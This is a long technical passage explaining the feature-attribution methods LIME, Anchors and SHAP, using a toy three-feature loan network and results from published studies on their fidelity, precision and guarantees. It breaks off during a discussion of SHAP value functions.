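| 0, 0, 1 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

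C gets exactly 0.7 because it adds that amount in every case. A adds 1 or nothing, depending on B, so its coefficient is an average of the two. Under these weights, B is on in a share 1/(1 + exp(−1/s²)) of the total weight, whatever the values of A and C. The coefficient of A equals that share, and so does the coefficient of B by symmetry. At s = 2 it is 0.56. (It approaches 1 for a very narrow kernel and 0.5 for a very wide one.)

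The surrogate accounts for 82 per cent of the weighted variance in the network's scores (weighted R² = 0.82). At the approval threshold of 0.6, the surrogate and the network agree on seven of the eight applicants. The exception is the applicant with C alone, whom the network approves and the surrogate refuses.

C ranks first by coefficient, although for this applicant switching off A lowers the score by 1 and switching off C lowers it by only 0.7. The ranking is correct for the weighted average over all eight combinations, but a user might reasonably think it describes the effect of removing one feature from this application.

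Setting K = 2 would make the explanation worse. C enters first, and A and B then tie for the remaining place. If LIME selects A, the surrogate becomes g = 0.56A + 0.70C and R² drops to 0.59. The applicant would read that A mattered but see nothing about B, although the network treats the two identically.

### What the fit guarantees

For a given set of altered inputs, weights and K features, weighted least squares finds the linear model with the smallest weighted squared error. This guarantee does not cover the choice of features, since the Lasso may miss the best set. The software also adds a mild penalty on large coefficients, but Garreau and von Luxburg found that it makes virtually no difference at the default settings.

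Even the best linear fit can be poor. For example, a network with the score ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A) outputs 1 if exactly one of A and B holds and 0 otherwise. For the input A = B = 1, the score is 0, and switching off either feature raises it to 1. With s = 2, LIME gives each feature a coefficient of −0.12, which looks like a weak effect, and the weighted R² is 0.03. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no accurate linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggested estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the altered inputs and showing it to the user, who cannot tell from the coefficients alone that the fit is poor.

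However, R² is an average, so users can't tell from even a high value where the surrogate is accurate. The kernel has no cutoff distance beyond which an altered input gets zero weight. In the table above, the applicant with every feature off still has almost half the weight of the original, and the surrogate's score for that applicant is wrong by 0.32.

The surrogate need not match the network even at the input itself. It gives 1.51 where the network gives 1.70, because least squares allows an error there if that reduces errors elsewhere. For tabular data, a mismatch is unavoidable whenever the network's score varies within a bin. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, so one surrogate has to approximate the network at both. SHAP, by contrast, requires the attributions to add up to the score. KernelSHAP, one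 way of computing them, is a LIME-style regression with different weights.

The explanation also cannot refer to anything outside the chosen features. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of patches cannot express it. Another example is a linear model that computes a picture's average brightness, which depends on every pixel. If LIME replaces each patch with its own average colour, the average brightness stays the same, so every patch gets a coefficient of zero.

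### What the coefficients measure

Garreau and several co-authors have worked out what LIME's coefficients approach as the number of altered inputs grows. In the simplest case, where all altered inputs have equal weight, a feature's coefficient in the standard image and table versions approaches the average output when the feature is on minus the average output when it is off. These averages cover all the changes the software makes to the other features, including those that take the input far from the original.

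LIME's explanation of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) proved this for text in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. A random forest is an average of decision trees, so an analyst can work out the explanation of each tree separately and then average them. Mardaoui and Garreau also showed that, when the model is linear, a word's coefficient in the explanation is approximately the model's weight for the word multiplied by the word's value in the document.

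The proven guarantee requires far more altered inputs than anyone could use. For a picture with 100 patches at the default kernel width, the bound in Garreau and Mardaoui's theorem exceeds 10⁴⁰, ignoring constants. But in their experiments on simple models, the software's default of 1,000 altered pictures gave coefficients close to the predicted ones.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for tabular data and any model with bounded outputs, LIME gives a column the model never uses a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. However, a column that matters a great deal can also get a coefficient of zero.

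Suppose a linear model adds 3 points for each unit of some column, whose values spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the input has a value of 1. With four bins, the input falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose average is 2.5. The other three bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, or −0.83 overall, so the coefficient is 3 × (2.5 + 0.83) = 10. With the same model and input but five bins, the input falls in the middle bin, from −2 to 2. That bin and the other four both average 0, so the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg reproduced this in an experiment with ten columns, where going from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

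The zero is correct for the comparison LIME makes, since being in the middle bin does not raise or lower the score compared with being elsewhere. But a user who wants to know whether the column affects the prediction would get the wrong answer.

The kernel width can have the same effect in a simplified version of LIME that measures distance in the original columns. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, tested this version on the function 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight additional columns that had no effect. At a width of 1, the two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the true slopes are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ disappeared. The default software avoids this problem for linear models because the width cancels out of the coefficients.

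Features that work only in combination get small coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that returns 1 if a certain shape is present and 0 if not. If the shape lies in one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of 1. If it extends over p patches, each gets about 1/2^(p−1) when the kernel is wide. Two patches get ½ each, like A and B in the example network. Ten get about 0.002 each, since a random alteration rarely leaves the other nine in place. An explanation limited to a few features could easily omit the shape and instead show some patch with a weak effect of its own.

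### Influence from far away

Because the coefficients are averages over altered inputs, they can also reflect parts of the model that do not affect the prediction. Consider a table with two columns, each split into four bins, giving 16 cells. A model returns 1 in one cell and 0 in the others. If all altered inputs count equally, column 1 gets a coefficient of 0.25 for an input inside that cell. It gets the same coefficient for an input in the same bin of column 1 but a different bin of column 2, even though changing column 1 alone would leave that input's output at 0. Garreau and von Luxburg call such effects artifacts. They expect fewer of them in tables with many columns, where inputs are less likely to line up in this way.

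Amoukou and Brunel (2026) make a related criticism of both LIME and SHAP in *Regional Explanations*, using a model that switches between two formulas. A simple version returns X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is negative or zero and X₃ + X₄ when it is positive. If X₆ is negative for the input, X₃ has no effect on the prediction. But many of the altered inputs have a positive X₆, where X₃ does affect the output. If the columns are independent and uniformly distributed between −10 and 10, and the input lies in the top quarter of both X₁ and X₃, LIME with equal weights gives each of them a coefficient of 5. A narrower kernel reduces the coefficient of X₃ because fewer of the heavily weighted inputs have a positive X₆.

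Amoukou and Brunel argue that a local attribution should be zero for a feature that neither influences the output nor depends statistically on one that does. Whether or not this rule suits every purpose, the example is a serious problem for anyone who reads LIME's coefficients as slopes at the input. More computing power would not help, because the calculation in the example is exact. ReLU networks are also made of linear pieces, so the objection applies to the kind of model that LIME users often want to explain.

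It is uncertain how much of the theory carries over to large networks. Garreau and Mardaoui found that, for smooth models, LIME should pick out roughly the same patches as *integrated gradients*, a method that averages the network's slopes as the picture gradually changes into its replacement. They compared the five highest-ranked patches from each method, dividing the number of shared patches by the number that appeared in either list. The score was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer but only 0.35 for InceptionV3, a network with 24 million parameters. A random list would have scored about 0.05, so the agreement on InceptionV3 was weaker but still above chance.

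*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) extends the analysis to a text classifier that uses *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much each word contributes to a combined representation in a transformer. The paper's formula for the coefficients closely matches LIME's output at the default settings, although the proof relies on a restrictive assumption about document length. Later stages of the model can cancel the influence of a word that has a positive attention score. LIME can detect this because it uses the model's final output, but the attention scores alone do not show it.

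### The evidence from 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. They trained logistic regression and decision tree classifiers to separate positive reviews from negative ones, using sets of 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They limited both kinds of classifier to at most ten words per prediction, so the correct words were known. LIME then produced explanations with K = 10 from 15,000 altered reviews. On average, these explanations contained over 90 per cent of the correct words for both classifiers and both sets of reviews.

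One competing method removed words one at a time and did much worse on the decision trees. Removing a single word often has no effect on a tree, just as removing A has no effect in the example network when B is already off. LIME removes many words together, so it can find some effects that the other method misses.

The experiment measured only the share of correct words that LIME found. If a prediction used four words, a list with all four and six irrelevant ones would still score 100 per cent. The score also ignores the size and sign of the coefficients. In the example network, any explanation that lists A, B and C would score 100 per cent, even if it gave A a negative coefficient. Neither classifier was a neural network, and both used the presence of words as features, which are the same features LIME used in its explanations.

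A second experiment tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to associate wolves with snow, using 20 photographs in which every wolf but no husky had a snowy background. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

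The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions after seeing LIME's explanations of those predictions.

| | Before the explanations | After |
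|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase from 12 to 25 is large and suggests that highlighted patches can draw attention to a flaw that people would otherwise overlook. But no control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look or the repeated questions. There was also no good model for comparison, so the result would have looked the same if explanations made people distrust every model. Snow is also an easy flaw for LIME to show, because it fills whole patches of a picture and anyone can recognise it, while a flaw like the sepia tone would have been much harder.

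Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a text classifier with an unintended flaw. It distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high importance to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On a separate collection of websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent. Removing many such words and retraining raised this to 69 per cent. The explanation thus helped reveal a real weakness, but recognising it required knowing that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

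## Finding an anchor and what it guarantees

LIME fits a linear surrogate around one input but does not state how far from that input its coefficients apply, so a reader cannot tell whether they hold for a similar input. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the surrogate with an if-then rule, which applies to exactly those inputs that meet its conditions. A rule is an *anchor* for a prediction if the prediction almost always stays the same when the rule holds, even as the other features vary.

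"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" includes the example of a network that classified "This movie is not bad" as positive. A reader who saw a positive LIME coefficient for "not" might expect the word to improve any review, which is wrong for "not good". The anchor is the pair "not" and "bad", and the network almost always predicts a positive review when both words are present. The rule does not cover reviews that lack either word.

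### Precision and coverage

Let x be the input to explain, f(x) the network's decision, R a rule that x satisfies, and z an altered input from the perturbation distribution. Then

precision(R) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies R)

coverage(R) = P(z satisfies R)

Adding conditions to a rule can only lower its coverage. A rule that fixes every feature always has a precision of 1, but it covers little beyond x itself. Anchors therefore looks for the rule with the largest coverage, subject to

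P(precision(R) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Ribeiro and colleagues set the precision threshold τ to 0.95, so a rule can have exceptions for up to one in twenty of the inputs it covers. Anchors can only estimate precision from a sample of queries, and δ, which they set to 0.05, limits the chance that the estimate is too optimistic.

How the inputs are altered depends on the kind of data. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words outside the rule with others of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. For tables, they kept the columns in the rule and copied the rest from a random row of a validation set. For photographs, they kept the patches in the rule and laid another picture over the rest.

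### The search

The number of possible rules doubles with each added feature, so Anchors builds rules one condition at a time and keeps only the most promising ones at each length, ten by default. This method is called *beam search*.

1. Start with the empty rule, which every input satisfies.
2. Extend each rule in the beam by one more condition that x meets. Discard any extension whose coverage is no larger than that of the best anchor so far.
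3. Query the network to find the ten extensions with the highest precision. These form the new beam.
4. For each of them, keep querying until it is clear whether the precision is above or below τ. A rule that passes becomes the best anchor if its coverage is the largest so far.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when no extensions remain.

Most of the work is in step 3, because the precisions are unknown and every query takes time. Anchors allocates queries among the candidate rules using KL-LUCB, an algorithm Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013 for the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines. Each rule corresponds to a machine, and to play it, Anchors draws an altered input that satisfies the rule, queries the network, and scores 1 if the prediction stayed the same and 0 if it changed.

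To find the single best rule, KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each candidate rule's precision. At every step it samples from two rules: the one with the highest average precision so far and, among the others, the one with the highest upper limit. It stops when the second rule's upper limit is at most ε above the first rule's lower limit, with ε = 0.1 by default. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best. Clearly worse candidates get few queries because they soon stop being selected.

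The "KL" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which determines the width of the intervals. If a share p of n queries kept the prediction, a true precision of q remains plausible as long as

n · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln(1/δ)

If every query so far has kept the prediction, then p = 1, the condition becomes n · ln(1/q) ≤ ln 20, and 59 queries are enough to rule out a precision below 0.95. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes an earlier version of the method, called aLIME, which used Hoeffding bounds. These do not become narrower when p is close to 1, so the same conclusion would take about 600 queries. Both figures are for a single test. The search runs many tests, so it needs a stricter threshold. Rules with a precision close to τ need many queries under either bound. If the network keeps its prediction in 96 per cent of the queries,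 it takes about 2,700 queries to establish that the precision exceeds 0.95.

### An anchor for the example network

The example network approves an applicant if C = 1 or if A and B are both 1. The applicant here has A = B = C = 1, and the perturbation distribution sets each feature to 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.625 | 1 |
| A | 0.75 | 0.5 |
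| B | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.25 |

With τ = 0.95, the search tests the three rules with one condition and finds that only C passes. All longer rules have coverage of 0.25 or less, so Anchors discards them without querying the model and returns "if C, then approve".

The rule is correct for all four applicants it covers. But it is only a sufficient condition for approval, and the applicant could easily mistake it for a necessary one. The network would approve this applicant even without C, because A and B together are also sufficient. The search never tests that combination. LIME's explanation of the same prediction at least included A and B, with coefficients of 0.56 each.

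A different applicant's anchor can reveal the second route. For an applicant who has A and B but not C, no single condition has a precision above 0.75, and the search returns "if A and B, then approve". For the refused applicant who has only A, it returns "if neither B nor C, then refuse". That rule is also correct, but it does not show that gaining either B or C would be enough for approval.

### The experiments of 2018

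Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well one explanation predicts the model's decisions on other inputs. They used three datasets, in which the model predicted whether a person in census records earns over $50,000, whether a released prisoner would be rearrested, and whether a loan would end in default or late payment. The results below are for a neural network with two layers of 50 units. "Naive" means that a simulated user applied each LIME explanation to every test case.

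| Data | Precision: anchors | Precision: naive LIME | Coverage: anchors | Coverage: tuned LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The anchors were much more precise but left most cases undecided. An average anchor for the rearrest model applied to about one test case in ninety, whereas the naive user answered every time. For a fairer comparison, a second simulated user applied LIME's linear model only when its predicted probability was above a cut-off, tuned to match the anchors' precision. This user covered more cases than the anchors on two of the tables and fewer on the third. A real user could not set the cut-off this way, because the tuning relied on the test set. For these networks, the main advantage of anchors is that the user knows when to abstain.

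A study tested this with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They saw ten of a model's predictions, then one or two explanations, and then predicted the model's output on new cases or answered "I don't know". Besides the income and rearrest models, the study included a network that answers questions about a picture. The table shows the results after one explanation.

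| Task | LIME: answered | LIME: correct when answered | Anchor: answered | Anchor: correct when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 89.2% | 68.3% | 43.1% | 100.0% |
| Rearrest | 55.4% | 98.1% | 24.6% | 97.8% |
| First picture | 71.5% | 57.5% | 31.9% | 93.0% |
| Second picture | 54.2% | 76.3% | 27.3% | 98.9% |

On the income task, students with a LIME explanation got about 61 per cent of all the questions right and 28 per cent wrong. With an anchor they got 43 per cent right and none wrong. Which is better depends on how much harm a confident mistake would do. Students were also faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per prediction on that task against 28.5 with LIME, and 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

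Anchors did not lead to higher precision in every case. Students were as precise with one LIME explanation of the rearrest model as with one anchor, and after two explanations of the income model, they were slightly more precise with LIME, at 89.9 per cent against 87.4. The study is weak evidence about how a loan applicant would interpret a rule, because it had few tasks and few students, all of whom were familiar with terms such as "cross validation".

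### Which inputs the guarantee covers

The guaranteed precision applies to the altered inputs that Anchors generates. It can differ greatly from the precision on real cases, even with perfect sampling.

Suppose B holds for 98 per cent of all loan applicants but for only 10 per cent of the few who have A, and C holds for half of every group. Consider an applicant with A and B but not C. To test the rule "if A, then approve", Anchors keeps A and copies B and C from random rows. B almost always holds in these samples, so the estimated precision is 0.99 and Anchors returns the rule. But 90 per cent of real applicants with A lack B, and half of those also lack C. The network refuses the applicants who lack both, who make up 45 per cent of the people to whom the rule applies. The estimate is wrong because the copied values of B and C are realistic as a pair but not in combination with A.

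Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, measured a gap of this kind on MNIST images of handwritten digits. They requested anchors with a precision of 0.95 for a model that distinguishes 3s from 5s. Over 50 test images, the average precision was only 0.66, while guessing between two equally common digits would give 0.5. The model consisted of six boosted decision trees, so the result does not directly concern neural networks.

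Wang and colleagues also measured precision under a different distribution. They trained a probabilistic model of what digits look like, kept the pixels in each anchor, and drew 10,000 plausible completions of the rest. The 0.66 therefore shows that the guarantee transferred badly to realistic digits, not that Anchors broke it, since it never covered those images. Better rules existed. Their own search found sets of ten pixels with a precision of 0.99, but that search needs the trained model of the data and a classifier simple enough to average over that model. On the income data, which has far fewer features, the anchors reached 0.98.

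For photographs, the altered inputs are unrealistic composites. Ribeiro and colleagues explained why the network Inception-V3 labelled a picture "beagle", and some of the composites that kept the label showed the dog's head on a human body or under water. The network evidently does not need to see a dog's legs to give this label. But a precision of 0.95 over such composites does not estimate how often the rule would hold for photographs that people take.

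Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same input. If both have a precision of at least 0.95 under the same distribution, the inputs they share can make up at most 5 per cent of the sum of their coverages, because every shared input is an exception to at least one of the rules. This limit doesn't hold when the precisions are measured under different distributions, as they are for text and images, where Anchors generates the altered inputs from the particular input it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues consider conflicts unlikely and suggest alerting the user if one occurs, and perhaps raising τ.

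### Longer rules than necessary

The guarantee also does not ensure that an anchor has the largest possible coverage. Sometimes no short rule exists. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man who, according to a model, has a probability of only 0.57 of earning over $50,000. Almost any change to his record reverses the prediction, so his anchor lists nine of his twelve features. He can learn little from it except that his case is close to the boundary, and they concede that a LIME explanation may be more useful there.

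Such cases seem to be a minority. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2021) reports anchors for 991 predictions of a random forest trained on health survey data with 17 columns. About 71 per cent of the rules had one condition, but 17 had ten or more, and the longest had 16. The paper's own method, which uses the data's distribution, produced rules with at most seven conditions. This suggests that some of the long anchors came from the way Anchors samples, and that the predictions had shorter explanations.

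The search can also miss a short rule when every one-condition rule has the same precision. In the previous section, LIME failed on a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of A and B holds. Anchors can explain this network with a rule that fixes both A and B, which has a precision of 1. But *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) points out that the search may not find that rule if the network also receives many irrelevant features. Fixing A alone leaves the output at 1 half the time, and so does fixing any irrelevant feature, so the search can't use precision to tell A from the others.

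With 20 features and a beam of one rule, the search would add conditions at random until it picked A or B, and the final rule would have eight conditions on average instead of two. A beam of ten has a 76 per cent chance of including A or B in the first round, and if it does, the search finds the two-condition rule. With 1,000 features, that chance is 2 per cent.

Blanc and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing conditions according to *noise sensitivity*, which is how often the output changes when each feature has a small chance of being redrawn. If that chance is 10 per cent, this network's output changes 9.5 per cent of the time. Fixing an irrelevant feature doesn't change that rate, but fixing A or B lowers it to 5 per cent, so the algorithm picks one of them first. They prove that for most inputs the resulting rule is precise, and that its length depends on the average length of perfectly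 precise rules for that model, not on the number of features.

However, the proof requires yes/no features and assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is never true of real data. It also allows failure on a small share of inputs. The polynomial in the proof has such high exponents that, for a permitted error and failure rate of 10 per cent each, the bound on the rule's length exceeds 10⁵⁰ conditions, ignoring constants. The theorem shows that the search for short rules need not become hopeless as the number of features grows, but it gives no useful limit for any particular network.

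Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, found that for text, the standard software looks for the shortest rule instead of maximising coverage, because coverage takes a lot of computation and there is often no collection of documents to compute it from. The software also alters text differently from the 2018 paper, giving each word outside the rule a 50 per cent chance of being replaced with the token "UNK".

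This can remove an essential word from the explanation. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" only if a review contains both "good" and "great", and one review contains "good" once and "great" five times. If the rule includes only "good", the prediction changes only when all five copies of "great" disappear, which happens in one case in 32. The precision is 0.97, so the software can stop there. Because the review repeats "great" so often, a reader would never learn that the word was necessary.

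Lopardo and colleagues also proved that a simplified version of Anchors, which checks every possible rule, never selects a word that the classifier ignores. For linear classifiers on standard word-frequency features, they proved that it selects the words with the largest positive coefficients, after giving rarer words more weight. In their experiments on neural networks, the slope of the output with respect to each word played the same role as the coefficient. These experiments indicate that anchors for text often contain the words to which the network is most sensitive.

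### Rules proved for every input

A user who cannot tolerate exceptions needs a rule whose conditions form a sufficient set in the strict sense of Bassan and colleagues. When a rule leaves many features free, queries alone cannot practically confirm this, because any untested combination of their values could be an exception. A proof has to use the model's internal structure, so a method that provides one is no longer model-agnostic.

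Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, translate a model into logical constraints and give them to a solver. They start with a rule that fixes every feature, then go through its conditions one at a time and drop each one that the solver proves unnecessary.

On the example network, the final rule depends on the order in which we try to drop conditions. For the applicant with A = B = C = 1, trying A first, then B, then C leaves the rule "C", while trying C first leaves "A and B". Both rules are proved and neither contains a superfluous condition, but "C" covers twice as many applicants. Finding the shortest proved rule is even harder, as the complexity results for ReLU networks showed.

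Ignatiev and colleagues used the solver to check anchors for boosted trees on five datasets. In one case, the model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The rule that the solver proved for the pit viper has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. On two of the datasets, more than 99 per cent of anchors had at least one exception among the possible inputs. On two others, more than 80 per cent did.

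These percentages sound worse than they are. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 can have exceptions, but this test counts it as wrong if it has even one among millions of inputs. Some of the exceptions may also be impossible, such as an animal that has feathers and produces milk. But the toad is a real row in the data, and a user who read the anchor as a strict rule would have misclassified it.

Requiring a rule to be always right makes it longer. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on the income data, rules proved always right needed 4.3 conditions on average, while anchors had about two and were right 98 per cent of the time. Blanc and colleagues note that in extreme cases a single condition gives 99 per cent precision, but certainty requires every feature. For boosted trees, Ignatiev and colleagues' program took about as long as LIME and Anchors, but they report that the same kind of calculation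 was far less efficient on neural networks.

### The time an anchor takes

Ribeiro and colleagues generated each anchor in a few seconds to a few minutes. The search takes longer when the model takes longer to answer each query, so large language models are slow to explain. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and explaining one prediction took an average of 513 seconds. Explaining a prediction of a small neural network on the income data took 0.23 seconds.

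Their faster version reuses work from earlier explanations. If a new input resembles none in its memory, the method runs the ordinary search and stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8. When a similar input arrives, the method replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest match in the new input, for example "nice" for "best", and continues the search from there until the precision reaches 0.95. This reduced the time for Llama to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87 per cent. On the other models in the main comparison, the method was only about twice as fast, because queries made up less of the total time.

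The rules for Llama became slightly worse, as their average length rose from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. With reuse, the anchor for an input can also depend on which inputs the program explained before it.

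## Computing SHAP values and what they guarantee

For the applicant with A = B = C = 1, the anchor includes only C, and LIME's surrogate estimates the score at 1.51, while the exact score is 1.70. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the exact score among all the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method. It uses the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its players.

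### Averaging over every order

Suppose we start with no features and add them one at a time. A feature's marginal contribution is the change in the output when we add it. In the example network, A contributes nothing if we add it before B, and 1 point if we add it after. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders.

To calculate a SHAP value, we have to decide what the model outputs when only some features are present. The *value function* v(S) defines this output for each set S of features. The simplest choice for the example network is to set every absent feature to 0. Then v is 0 for A alone, 1 for A and B, and 1.7 for all three features. The three features can be added in six different orders.

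| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The averages add up to the applicant's score of 1.7, whereas switching off one feature at a time gave a total of 2.7. In each order, the point that A and B contribute jointly counts only once, toward whichever of the two joins later.

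For n features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For A, B alone comes first in one-sixth of the orders, and B and C both come first in one-third. A adds 1 point in each of these cases and nothing in the others, so its value is 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.5.

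### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Like LIME, SHAP explains a prediction with a linear surrogate whose inputs are ones and zeros for present and absent features. Lundberg and Lee want the surrogate's coefficients, called attributions, to have three properties. The first, *local accuracy*, means that the attributions and a constant add up to the model's output for the input. The constant is the output with no features present, which is 0 in the calculation above. The second, *missingness*, means that a feature absent from the input, such as a word that an email does not contain, gets an attribution of zero.

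*Consistency* requires that if a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not be lower in the second. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows how a method can fail this test. One decision tree outputs 80 for a patient with a fever and a cough, and 0 for anyone else. A second tree adds 10 to the first tree's output whenever the patient has a cough, so the cough matters more in the second tree.

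Saabas's older method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output at its split. If all four kinds of patient are equally common, the cough gets 40 points in the first tree but 25 in the second, because the second tree splits on it first. SHAP averages over both orders, so the cough gets 30 points in the first tree and 35 in the second.

According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, for a given value function, the Shapley values are the only attributions with all three properties. But these properties do not require the equal split between A and B. A method that always adds features in the order A, B, C would give them attributions of 0, 1 and 0.7. These add up to the score, and the method is consistent because the order never depends on the model.

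To rule out the fixed order, we need *symmetry*, which requires equal attributions for two features that contribute equally to every combination of the others. Young's 1985 theorem, on which Lundberg and Lee rely, includes symmetry as an axiom. They call it redundant in their setting, but the fixed order seems to be a counterexample.

Some evidence suggests that people find an equal split natural. Lundberg and colleagues showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the rise in risk, from the average of 20 up to 80, between the fever and the cough. Equal shares were the most popular answer. Fewer participants gave more to the fever, which the tree checks first, and fewer still gave more to the cough.

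The uniqueness theorem holds for every value function, so it does not help anyone choose one. Replacing absent features with zeros can give different Shapley values for the same prediction than replacing them with averages, and the theorem guarantees only that each set of values is unique for its own value function.

### KernelSHAP and the number of queries

KernelSHAP computes Shapley values with a weighted linear regression like LIME's, but with different weights. A combination with k of the n features present gets the weight

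(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. With ten features, a combination with nine present has a weight of 0.1, and one with five present has a weight of 0.0014. A combination with only one present also has a weight of 0.1. The regression therefore gives inputs with almost everything removed as much weight as inputs with almost nothing removed, whereas LIME's weights keep falling as more features disappear.

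The weight is infinite when every feature is present and when none is, so the surrogate must be exact in those two cases. With absent features set to 0, KernelSHAP's surrogate for the example network is g = 0.5A + 0.5B + 0.7C. It is off by 0.5 whenever exactly one of A and B holds. Local accuracy thus makes the fit worse elsewhere, and the mean squared error over the eight possible applicants is 0.125, compared with 0.064 for the LIME surrogate with s = 2.

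Calculating SHAP values exactly can take up to 2ⁿ evaluations of the value function, one for each combination of the n features. If the value function is an average, each evaluation can require many queries. KernelSHAP usually queries only a random sample of combinations, so its results can vary between runs. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer queries than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy.

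Approximation can change the ranking of features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP software's estimates with exact Shapley values on 3,200 predictions of small models with yes/no features. The software ranked every pair of features correctly for only 113 of the predictions. A single swapped pair counts as an error, even if the two features have almost equal Shapley values, so this result does not show how large the numerical errors were.

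Methods that use the model's structure can be much faster, but they are not model-agnostic. Lundberg and colleagues' Tree SHAP replaces the exponential calculation with one that takes polynomial time on decision trees. It explained a prediction of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which passes attributions backwards through the layers. Its results are approximate because it treats the features as independent and replaces the network's non-linear parts with linear ones.

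### What it means for a feature to be absent

Zero is a reasonable substitute for the value of an absent yes/no feature if "no" is a sensible point of comparison, but it makes less sense for a feature such as age. SHAP therefore often fills in absent features with values from a set of reference inputs, called the *background data*, and averages the model's outputs. The attributions then add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the background data.

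If all eight applicants in the example are equally common in the background data, the average score is 0.6. The remaining 1.1 points divide into 0.375 each for A and B and 0.35 for C. These values differ from the earlier ones because the baseline is now an average applicant instead of one with no features.

For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The column that adds 3 points per unit has an average of 0 and a value of 1 for the input being explained, so SHAP gives it 3. LIME gave it 10 with four bins and 0 with five. If the column's value were 0, SHAP would also give it 0, even though raising it by one unit would still add 3 points.

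When features depend on one another, there are two main ways to average over the absent ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines them as follows.

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X), given that X_S = x_S]

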